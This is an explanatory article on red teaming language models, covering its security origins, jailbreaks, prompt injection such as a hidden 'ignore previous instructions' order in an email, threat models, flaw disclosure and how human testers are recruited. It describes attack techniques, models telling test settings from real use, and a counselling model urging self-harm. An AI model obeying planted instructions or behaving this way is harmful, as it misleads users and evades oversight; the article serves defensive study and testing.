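# Red teaming language models and the people who use them

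## What red teaming and language models are

Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find a system's failures. They report what they find so that the system's owner can fix it before a real attacker exploits it. The practice began in armies and spread to computer security. Since about 2022, companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have also used the term for their own attempts to make a model misbehave. People still disagree about how much of the older practice these companies have adopted.

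### From war games to computer networks

The colours in "red team" and "blue team" come from war games. In Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the formal term to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team stood for the United States. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran such simulations for the US government.

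Computer security borrowed the idea in stages. In the 1970s, government-sponsored "tiger teams" broke into shared computers to look for security flaws. Majumdar and colleagues recount that the National Security Agency pioneered red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems. After the attacks of September 2001, red teams went beyond networks and also tested door locks and whether a caller could trick employees into revealing passwords.

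A case from Microsoft illustrates three basic security terms. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an application that processed users' videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common free program for handling video. A specially built video file could make the server send requests to internal resources that outsiders should not be able to reach. This flaw, which had nothing to do with the application's AI model, is a vulnerability, a weakness that makes an attack possible. The video file is an exploit, the concrete input or procedure that takes advantage of the weakness. The patch is the correction, in this case a newer version of FFmpeg. The engineers also moved the component into an environment cut off from the network.

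Red teaming is most similar to penetration testing. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives seven definitions of *penetration testing*. In the plainest, assessors working under set constraints try to defeat a system's security features. NIST's entry for *red team* describes people who emulate a particular kind of opponent against an organisation's defences and also demonstrate what works for the defenders. So a penetration tester looks for a way in, while a red team starts from an adversary with a goal and pursues that goal by any route the rules allow, often without warning the staff on duty. Security engineers describe the adversary in a threat model, which sets out who might cause harm, what they want, what access they have and what counts as success. The two activities overlap in practice, and in one of NIST's seven definitions penetration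 testers also mimic real attacks.

An audit is a different thing. Auditors check an organisation against requirements that somebody wrote down beforehand. Feffer and colleagues pass on a warning from the security researchers Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one can lead people to share less about possible weaknesses. Nor does a clean result certify anything. As CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* (2025) puts the point, an exercise can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University.)

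Benchmarks are the other common way of examining a model. A benchmark is usually a static test, with fixed inputs and a score for the model's outputs, and no user takes part. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, compare benchmarking to the checks that programmers rerun after every change to their code, and red teaming to finding a new bug and writing a check for it. Benchmarks make it easy to rank many models on the same questions, but they can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore treat the two as complementary, because what a red team discovers can become the basis of a later benchmark.

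### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training on vast amounts of text has adjusted so that the model predicts what comes next. The text it receives is the prompt. From the prompt the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

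*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Take an invented case in which only two openings are possible, "Sorry" with a score of 2 and "Sure" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1 the model opens with "Sure" about 12 per cent of the time; at 0.5, less than 2 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero the model always takes the top-scoring token. Everything after the first token depends on it, so one unlikely draw can turn a refusal into an answer.

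Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request varies between refusal, partial help and full compliance. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that fix the sequence of random draws). Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests drew more than one kind of response.

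That range is not the chance that a dangerous request gets through. The models had only 7 to 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading ones, and their answers were inconsistent mostly where the rule itself is unclear. In Larsen's rough keyword sort, 89 per cent of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than sixteen of the twenty answers fell in the same class, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Testing a request more than once is still useful, because for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single try matched the verdict from repeated sampling only 92.5 per cent of the time.

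Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely stop a model from giving different answers to the same prompt, because other customers' traffic can still affect the output. Computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* that the order varies with how many requests the server is handling together.

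After its first training, a model will continue almost any text, helpful or vile. Developers then train it further, first on examples of good responses and then on people's ratings of its answers. The part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests is called safety training. It shifts the probabilities of the model's responses without adding a rule that the program checks before replying, so a refusal is a strong tendency.

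A company that builds a product on the model adds system instructions, text that it puts ahead of the user's message to set the model's role and limits. It may also add filters that screen what goes in and out, a search engine, or access to a customer's files. A red team tests the model together with these additions, and the combination is called the target system. The same model might help with short stories in one product and summarise patient records in another, and its errors would have very different consequences in each. A product can also fail in ways its model did not. *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, reports that more than 20 Microsoft specialists tested the raw GPT-4 model, and that more than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the search product built on it, and found new risks.

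Language models are opaque, meaning that testers cannot work out a model's behaviour by reading its code or weights, as they could in principle with ordinary software. They must learn it from the model's outputs. When a prompt produces something harmful, Bullwinkel and colleagues write, the team has little insight into why it worked or which other prompts would do the same. Outputs have also become a less reliable guide. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

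### Jailbreaks, injections and judges

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak can be simple. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts images and text. It usually refused illegal requests made in text, but often complied when the testers put the same kind of instruction on an image.

Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf. As *AutoPI* (2026) describes it, the model follows the planted text as a command when it should process it as data. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who sends a message to someone whose assistant summarises email. The message contains a hidden order to ignore previous instructions and show a malicious link. The victim is the user, who has only asked for a summary. Usage in the literature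 is looser. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, for example, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) call the planted kind "indirect" prompt injection and use the plain term to cover malicious instructions in the attacker's own prompt as well.

An injected instruction can do more harm when the model is an agent, a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or running code. The instruction can then make the agent forward the inbox as well as misreport its contents.

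A judge must also decide whether an attack worked. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for forbidden words, or another model that classifies the answer. The result can depend on the judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found inconsistent answers to 32 per cent of the requests with one model as judge and to 27.3 per cent with another.

### How the term reached language models

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, when it targeted older kinds of machine-learning models and ordinary software flaws. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind used one language model to write attack questions for another, and that August OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, 41 in all, to probe GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and users soon posted jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of the people doing this over the winter for *Summon a Demon and Bind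 It*, including research scientists, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. They write that formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time. By August 2023 the White House was co-hosting a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands signed up to attack eight models. In October President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, mentioned red teaming eight times.

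### What the word covers

People now use "red teaming" in two main senses. The first is testing a system's security, meaning whether an attacker can steal data, reach internal machines or take over an account. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a little-spoken language to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The second sense is testing whether a model produces harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Such output counts as a failure even without any break-in.

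CSET objected in 2023 that the second sense was crowding out the first. Public exercises such as the DEF CON contest consisted almost entirely of typing prompts, which some experts thought was closer to software stress testing, where a program is pushed to its limits, than to red teaming as security professionals know it. Focusing on prompts also leaves out attacks that don't use the chat window, such as copying the model or poisoning its training data, and AI systems that don't take language as input. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) makes many of the same criticisms but keeps the term, arguing that AI red teaming should count as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming and that its teams should also test the non-AI components. Majumdar and colleagues want something broader than either. They argue that red teaming began as a way of questioning a plan before anyone built it,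 and that attacking a finished model comes too late for that.

CSET is right about what gets overlooked, but its point about prompting is weaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that real attackers favour methods that take little effort. A person typing at a chatbot may therefore be imitating an adversary closely, if they have one in mind. One of the DEF CON challenges was to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem. It is hard to say which adversary that was meant to imitate, so "stress test" is a better name for it.

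The loose use of the term also causes practical problems. Feffer and colleagues compared six public exercises and found no agreement on scope, on which threats to consider or on what to disclose. In one, testers short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. After work like this, a company can truthfully say it has "red-teamed" a model, but a regulator will learn very little from that claim.

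Practitioners also disagree about whether the tester has to play an adversary. Most participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop thought so, but some practitioners do not, and Microsoft's team includes cases with no attacker. Its testers have held long conversations with a chatbot while playing a person in distress. They have also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses, fifty times per prompt, and counted the men and women by hand. Neither exercise is red teaming under a strict definition. Yet Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles upon it than when someone works to extract it, and they observe that most safety research assumes hostile intent.

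A person who describes chest pain to a chatbot to find out whether to call an ambulance is not trying to exploit the chatbot. A test designed around attackers may miss problems that affect this kind of user.

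## What carries over from a security engagement and what does not

A security red team works in engagements, which are jobs with a client, a fixed scope and an end date. Most follow the same stages. The two sides agree on rules and choose an adversary to imitate. The team then scans the target, exploits the weaknesses it finds and reports them to the client, who fixes them. Most of this suits a chatbot, including one that people consult about chest pain. But some stages depend on facts about ordinary software that aren't true of a language model, chiefly that a flaw is in a particular place in the code and that somebody can fix it there.

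### Which stages the two literatures cover

The most detailed comparison is in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a September 2025 position paper by Anusha Sinha, Keltin Grimes and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University. It draws on an earlier review, by several of the same people, of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming. The reviewers noted which stages of an engagement each paper mentioned. The security papers covered more of the stages, but none described a team exploiting an AI component. All 99 AI papers described this, and none of them reported preparing for the engagement, scanning, analyzing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software.

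These zeros probably reflect what people publish as well as what they do. A consultant who spends a week agreeing on scope with a client has little reason to write a paper about it, unlike someone who invents a jailbreak. Microsoft's testers exploit ordinary software in AI products, as the outdated video program showed, so the zeros can't describe the whole field. Still, a newcomer who learned AI red teaming from these papers would read almost nothing about setting up an engagement or looking beyond the model.

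### The agreement

Before testing begins, a security team and the host organisation write rules of engagement that set the scope, the adversary, the forbidden actions and the legal position. Sinha and colleagues list duties for both sides. The host should state what it wants from the exercise, protect good-faith testers from legal action and let them publish after a grace period. The team should stay within the agreed bounds, keep to the chosen threat model and report its findings through the agreed channel.

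Testers of a language model can adopt nearly all of this, but they need to describe the target more closely, including its system instructions and filters. Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for red teams, which starts with the exact version of the model and the safeguards already in place. Another question concerns the threshold of acceptable risk. A bank would hardly agree in advance to a tolerable number of break-ins, but a model that draws its words at random will produce some bad answers, so the parties need to decide how many are too many, and of what kind. Sinha and colleagues would also limit testers' exposure to disturbing material and offer them help afterwards.

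Outsiders without a contract are worse off. A tester can only find out whether a model will produce forbidden output by asking for it, which the provider's terms may prohibit. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading providers often give good-faith researchers no protection.

### The threat model, with and without a villain

Security teams base their profiles of attackers on real ones and describe their behaviour as tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as gaining access; a technique is a method for that stage, such as a deceptive email; a procedure is the exact series of steps. The public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK lists behaviour that defenders have observed, so a team can copy the behaviour of a particular criminal group.

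AI red teams could also define a threat model, but often don't. Sinha and colleagues cite critics who complain that jailbreak researchers leave the threat model unstated and pursue small gains in success rate without considering whether a web search would turn up the same content. Among the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, some assumed an adversary who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can poison the training data or run a private copy of the model with its safety training removed.

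Success is also harder to judge than in a security engagement, where an attacker either has the customer database or doesn't. Feffer and colleagues found that 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms they thought nobody would defend, such as leaking private information.

Based on Microsoft's testing of more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues propose describing a threat in five parts: the system under test; the actor the testers imitate; that actor's tactics, techniques and procedures; the weakness that makes the failure possible; and the impact. The actor need not be malicious. The scammer who attacks an email assistant is their example, but the colleague in the last column is invented.

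| Part of the scheme | A scammer | An innocent colleague |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's email | The same assistant |
| Actor | A scammer who wants the user to open a malicious link | A colleague who wants comments on a newsletter |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Hides an order in an email to ignore earlier instructions and show the link | Pastes in a template that still contains the line "delete everything above" |
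| Weakness | The model does not reliably separate instructions from the text it is summarising | The same |
| Impact | The user opens the link and may lose data | The summary leaves out an earlier message and the user misses a deadline |

An assistant that summarizes email may mistakenly follow instructions in a message, whether a scammer or a colleague wrote it, but testers should treat the two cases differently. A scammer can send ten thousand emails and keep rewriting the message until it works, so testers who imitate him should look for the most effective wording and worry about even a low success rate. The colleague writes one email and isn't trying to influence the assistant. To study her case, testers would collect ordinary emails that happen to contain instructions and count how often the assistant summarizes them incorrectly.

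The scheme fits her less well. She has a procedure that somebody else can repeat, but no tactics. It is also hard to locate the weakness in the system. If a person with chest pain leaves out a symptom and the chatbot doesn't ask about it, the failure lies in the exchange between them, and none of the five headings is an obvious place to record that.

### Scanning

For ordinary software, scanning is largely mechanical. A program lists the machines on a network and the software versions they run, and the team looks those versions up in catalogues of known flaws. Free collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit include many of these tools. Security teams use them to deal with the easy flaws first, since real attackers start there too.

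The nearest equivalent for a language model is to run a set of known jailbreaks against it. Finding one that works is useful, but a clean result means much less than it would for a network. The three properties that Sinha and colleagues say distinguish AI from traditional software help explain why.

They call the first property domain. Developers use AI for tasks that ordinary programs do badly, such as recognising images, writing text or driving cars, and testers need tools suited to those tasks. For example, security researchers working on self-driving cars built simulators to estimate whether an attack on the cars' communications could cause a collision. They use the second property, emergence, to mean that models succeed and fail in ways people do not predict. A failure may appear only in a rare situation, or may come from a piece of training data whose effect shows up much later. Common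 software flaws, by contrast, tend to come from a single mistake, such as forgetting to check what a user typed. The third property, opacity, means that testers have only the model's outputs to work from.

Some of these differences are deeper than others. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, security has already absorbed the internet, cloud computing and household devices, each with its own tools, so a new domain is not unusual. They also concede that a tester often has to treat a closed commercial program as a black box. But somebody at the company can read that program's source code, while even the developer of a language model can't interpret its weights. Emergence is the most serious obstacle to scanning, because a scanner works from a list of known flaws, and nobody can list unpredicted failures in advance.

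Testers can still scan the rest of the product in the usual way, and such a scan should find problems like an outdated video program. The AI tools available in September 2025 helped little with this. According to Sinha and colleagues, most were research code without regular maintenance, and they ignored much of the software around the model.

### Exploitation

A scanner's finding is only a possible weakness until the team shows, in the exploitation stage, that an attacker could use it and what would follow. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) think AI testers should keep requiring such evidence, though they also describe a case in which the usual evidence would never appear.

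A company's security staff use an AI assistant to summarise alerts and suggest how serious each one is. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant will later retrieve. The assistant follows them, downgrades a serious incident and fails to pass it to a human analyst. Testers who counted only break-ins would have nothing to report, because the attacker did not steal a password, enter a server or alter a database.

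Allahbakhsh and colleagues would therefore widen the definition of a penetration to include any case where an adversary can feasibly get the AI to behave in a way that defeats a purpose of the system. A finding needs a stated threat model, a realistic path for the adversary, observable behaviour, and a purpose that the behaviour defeats. Much of what people post online as jailbreaks would fail this test. A chatbot's rude reply counts only if avoiding rude replies is one of the system's purposes and an adversary could plausibly cause the reply. The case of the colleague with the newsletter also fails, because she isn't an adversary and the definition excludes accidents.

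An exploit that works against one copy of a program will usually work against an identical copy, but a prompt may work against the same language model only three times out of ten. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore accept that the evidence may be a probability, where a security tester would normally show a chain of steps that always succeeds. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, cites a finding that most testing tools for language models treat each run as an isolated event when they should pool results over many runs.

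### The report

A good security report states the conditions under which the system is vulnerable, what the attacker must be able to do, the steps, the result and a recommended repair. Defenders can then repeat the attack before and after the repair. All of this carries over to language models, but a report on a model also needs the number of attempts and successes, and as much as possible about the circumstances, including the model's version, its settings and the earlier conversation.

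Forms for reporting flaws often have no fields for details that developers need. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, whether through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms the researchers examined record only the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box.

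Company red teams vary in how much they publish. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, only three led to public examples of the harmful behaviour, including one for which Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks. None of the six came with a full account of its cost, though this would have been safe to publish and would have helped outsiders plan their own tests. Feffer and colleagues want every report to give at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the company did about the findings, and what other tests the model underwent.

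### Repair without a patch

An engineer who repairs ordinary software changes the faulty lines, and the team reruns the exploit. If the exploit fails, that flaw is normally gone. A language model has no faulty lines to change. Developers can train it on attacks that worked, which is called adversarial training, and it may then refuse those prompts. But this is weak evidence that it will refuse the same attacks when they are reworded. The extra training can also create new problems. Feffer and colleagues cite a finding that safety measures left models refusing harmless requests, such as one about buying a can of Coke.

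Prompt injection shows the problem most clearly, because it resembles SQL injection, a flaw that programmers know how to fix. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into, say, a website's search box, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why language models have no such fix. A model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted text together in one prompt and enforces no boundary between them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he warned that defenders may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should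 concentrate on limiting its impact.

Ordinary security has long-lived flaws too. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and the protocol that networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, which is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers deal with such flaws by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder, and layering defences so that no single failure is fatal. The same approach can protect a product built on a language model. The owner of the email assistant could prevent it from displaying links from unknown senders, whatever the model writes. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend break-fix cycles, in which teams attack, repair and attack again until the system resists a wide range of attacks.

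Layers of defence work best when the harm needs a further step, such as opening a link or sending a file, because ordinary software can block that step. Bad medical advice does harm when someone reads it and acts on it, and software can't stop them from acting. The owner can filter the advice before anyone reads it, but the filter has to distinguish good advice from bad, and it will make mistakes too.

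Because the underlying weakness persists, Sinha and colleagues want to record it separately from its instances. Security already does this with two public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of mistake, such as SQL injection. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) records particular flaws, such as an SQL injection in one version of one product. Similarly, prompt injection through email would be a class, and the hidden message that makes a given assistant show a malicious link would be an instance. An owner could then truthfully mark the instance as fixed while the class stayed open.

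The proposal is sensible, but instances will be hard to count. Two SQL injections in the same program are different flaws if they exploit different lines of code. Nobody has an equally good way to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are one flaw or two.

### What disclosure is for

In software, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and waits an agreed time before publishing so that the vendor can produce a patch. If no patch is coming, the delay has to serve some other purpose, such as giving companies that use the model time to cut off its access to sensitive files. Sinha and colleagues expect these cases to need longer delays and more parties. Models with openly downloadable weights are especially difficult because the developer cannot recall the copies. But during a longer delay, users go on trusting a system that a few insiders know to be weak.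 Delay makes most sense for a particular working attack. Keeping a class of attack such as prompt injection secret achieves little, because everyone in the field already knows about it.

Milad Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data and notified OpenAI 90 days before publishing. Feffer and colleagues write that OpenAI responded only after publication, by making the attack less likely to succeed and forbidding it in its terms of use. Sinha and colleagues write that Google later released models with the same weakness, and they think better coordination might have prevented this.

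Coordination was still poor in 2026. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases of incidents. They count as a flaw any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if nobody intended harm or has been harmed yet. Three of the twelve systems accept anonymous reports. One form has 53 fields and another has seven. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers make reports public or share them with competitors, even where the same attack would probably work on several models, so a researcher who wants to alert every affected developer has to fill in a separate form for each. Many don't, and jailbreaks end up on social media. Longpre and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be decades behind software flaw reporting.

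Google and OpenAI also separate reports of security vulnerabilities from reports of harmful content. Google's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities covers three of the company's four categories of prompt attack, and researchers have to send content violations elsewhere. OpenAI has one form for vulnerabilities and another for harmful content. A person who has received dangerous advice must therefore work out which kind of failure it was before reporting it.

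Longpre and colleagues built a system, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a reporter fill in one form with six required fields and choose who receives it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced it on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration, and only a few organisations accept reports from it so far. It is not yet known whether the system leads to faster repairs. A new European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, may also make flaws easier to report. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, organisations that follow it must publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. The standard is not itself law. HackerOne runs such reporting programmes for companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

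### A branch of security or a separate discipline?

Sinha and colleagues argue for treating red teaming as a branch of security mainly because attackers will take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in the model or in the software around it. A team that tests only one of the two therefore doesn't imitate a real attacker. Parts that are safe on their own can also fail in combination. This argument is hard to dispute for break-ins. The Microsoft operation began with prompts in a little-spoken language and ended with a script extracting private data, and someone testing only prompts or only the network would not have found the whole route.

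The claim that AI and software have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, even if the two are different in kind, goes too far. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of emergence, opacity and flaws that have no patch.

Sinha and colleagues also overstate how far their opponents separate AI red teaming from security. As an example of the opposing view, they cite *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which proposes new centres for coordinating reports of AI flaws. Yet the paper presents its main recommendations, including flaw reports and disclosure programmes, as conventions borrowed from software security. They also cite an account of an industry panel, which also appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming*. One panellist, Gavin Klondike, calls AI red teaming more holistic than traditional red teaming because it takes in safety, ethics and the behaviour of the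 system. But AI red teaming could have this wider scope and still be a branch of security.

Failures that involve no attacker provide a better argument for separation. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces today's public exercises partly to military and computer security and partly to public issues such as content moderation, the work of deciding what people may post online. Security training is little help in judging whether a reply would encourage a distressed person to harm themselves. Sinha and colleagues more or less accept this, since they tell security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about such harms. Majumdar and colleagues also want AI red teams to learn from security, but they admit that its practices may not transfer because AI systems are so unpredictable and so much depends on the people around them.

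Security red teaming also has problems of its own, and clients may still ignore an AI red team that follows good security procedures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that organisations frequently give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to enforce repairs, which can create a false sense of security. It adds that there is still no general standard for testing an AI company's defences against the most capable attackers, such as states trying to steal a model's weights.

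*AI Red Teaming* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), places AI red teaming within the broader practice of testing and evaluation, which engineers have applied to software for more than four decades. CISA urges AI evaluators to build on that work rather than start again. This seems the most useful classification, because testing need not involve an adversary. CISA's definition has its own flaw, though, because it describes AI red teaming as third-party evaluation, which would exclude Microsoft's in-house team.

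The security engagement is still the best available template for the agreement, the report and the follow-up, whoever the user is. It also helps testers decide what to look for when they test for attacks, but it helps much less with conversations in which no one means harm.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk of generative AI comes close to security theater, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They allow that companies may use red teaming well in private, but they object to its use in public as an answer to every regulatory concern.

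Feffer and colleagues draw their evidence from six exercises, each of which turned up problematic behaviour. None led to a decision not to release the model. Companies often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the problems were gone. In the research literature, most of the weaknesses that researchers reported to developers also persisted. Feffer and colleagues suggest a reason for the lack of drastic action: employees have a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while outside testers might recommend it but usually have no power to enforce it.

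The release decisions are weaker evidence than they seem. A client who learns of a flaw normally repairs or contains it and carries on, so security tests are not usually judged by whether the product is cancelled. Majumdar and colleagues say an organisation should know about every risk its red team finds but need not fix them all. They would still call the exercise performative if nobody tracked the findings or checked the repairs. Feffer and colleagues also report that in all six cases red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their sample is small, dates from the early years of the practice, and includes only what companies chose to disclose.

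The complaint about follow-up still holds after these replies. Sinha and colleagues respond with two practices from security, agreed duties and coordinated disclosure. Their response is a remedy more than a rebuttal, and Sinha, Feffer and Hoda Heidari co-wrote both the paper that makes the complaint and the one that proposes the remedy. The remedy also depends on a host that wants to know the results and will act on them, and according to *AI Security Priorities*, many hosts of ordinary security tests fall short of this.

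A legal duty could create some of the missing pressure. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required documented adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to *What is AI Red Teaming?*, a guide from the security vendor Mindgard. These are broadly the most capable models. Because companies must document the tests, a regulator can examine more than a statement that testing took place. How much the regulator learns will depend on whether the documents give the threat model, the number of attempts and what happened to each finding. Article 55 covers the model, so it does not by itself require anyone to test the email assistant that another company builds on it.

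## How human testers are chosen and instructed

In a manual exercise, people write the attacks, usually by typing messages to a chatbot. The organisers recruit the testers, brief them, give them access to the model, label the conversations and report the results. Their decisions at each step affect which failures they find.

### Anthropic's exercise of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the 38,961 attacks it released. Several later studies adopt parts of its method or use it as a point of comparison.

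Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States, 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. It paid the Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Testers had to get the AI "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" while avoiding obvious profanity and keeping to one topic per conversation. Anthropic suggested a few topics, left the rest to the testers' creativity, and deliberately did not define "harmful".

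Testers used a chat page to talk to one of twelve models, which differed in size and safety measures. They did not know which one they were talking to. Before starting, each tester briefly described the planned attack. After every message, the page showed two replies, and the tester chose the more harmful one. Because the models' replies vary randomly, showing two gave testers twice as many opportunities to catch a bad one. Their choices also became training data for a separate model that scores replies for harmfulness. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, where a turn is one message and its reply.

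At the end of each conversation, testers rated their success from 0 to 4. They reported succeeding about 35 per cent of the time. Three other workers then rated each of 1,000 sampled conversations and tagged its topics. The ratings often differed. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure.

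Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the collection. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Some reused a template, asking for insulting terms for different groups and changing the first letter each time, which was efficient because Anthropic paid by the set. The researchers saw no requests for malicious programs, although the models had learned from Python code. They could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they did not want to restrict testers. Anthropic's own staff found by informal testing that one model would turn offensive if they asked it to enter "4chan mode", after an abusive web forum, but the released attacks contain nothing of this type. Anthropic also did not know whether testers who asked for bomb-making instructions could tell a working recipe from nonsense.

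### What has changed since 2022

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods. People did the attacking in 38 of them, and the other 190 were automated.

The reviewers found that red teaming exercises vary in thirteen ways. Five concern the instructions: how narrowly they specify a risk, how long they are, whether they give examples, whether they define harm, and what conduct they permit. The other eight concern how the exercise is arranged: the testers' expertise, the target, the division of roles, the evaluation method, the submission format, limits on time or queries, whether everyone works at the same time, and the incentives.

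Anthropic's exercise had crowdworkers test the model through a chat page and gave them no definition of harm. Later organisers have recruited licensed professionals and security specialists, given testers access to deployed agents, let them work for up to two weeks or offered prize money. Some give testers a list of harms with criteria for each. Two teams testing the same system for the same kind of harm can therefore receive almost entirely different instructions.

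### Attacking without a brief

Most of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed in the winter of 2022–23 received no instructions. They attacked models mainly out of curiosity or for fun, and typically spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on one attack. They relied on intuition and on tricks they had seen online. One compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete", and others compared it to magic or alchemy because they combined techniques without knowing why the combinations worked.

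Inie and colleagues compiled 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. Some testers wrote a request in computer code. Others asked for an ordinary forum post and then for increasingly nasty versions. One asked how to get more paper clips and kept raising the quantity until the model explained how to turn the whole world into paper clips.

Most of the interviewees kept poor records, and many thought they should do better. Their prompts also stopped working as developers updated the models. They judged success by their own goals. Professionals looked for failures, while hobbyists often just wanted the model to follow instructions. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what people try, but not of how often it works. The sample is also mostly male. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and four agreed to take part.

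One tester said that when he described some ordinary problems to a counselling model he was testing, without trying to trick it, the model told him he should probably kill himself.

Another interviewee worked more systematically, using a grid with sensitive attributes such as race, gender and age along one side and angles of attack along the other. Filling in every square shows where a model is weakest and stops testers from returning to their favourite subjects.

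### Matching people to the harm

Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used a program to write each tester's instructions by filling in a template. The instructions specified a rule to make the model break, how hard to push, and a kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. Testers chose their own topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. The 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model in January 2024, averaging about 16 turns per conversation.

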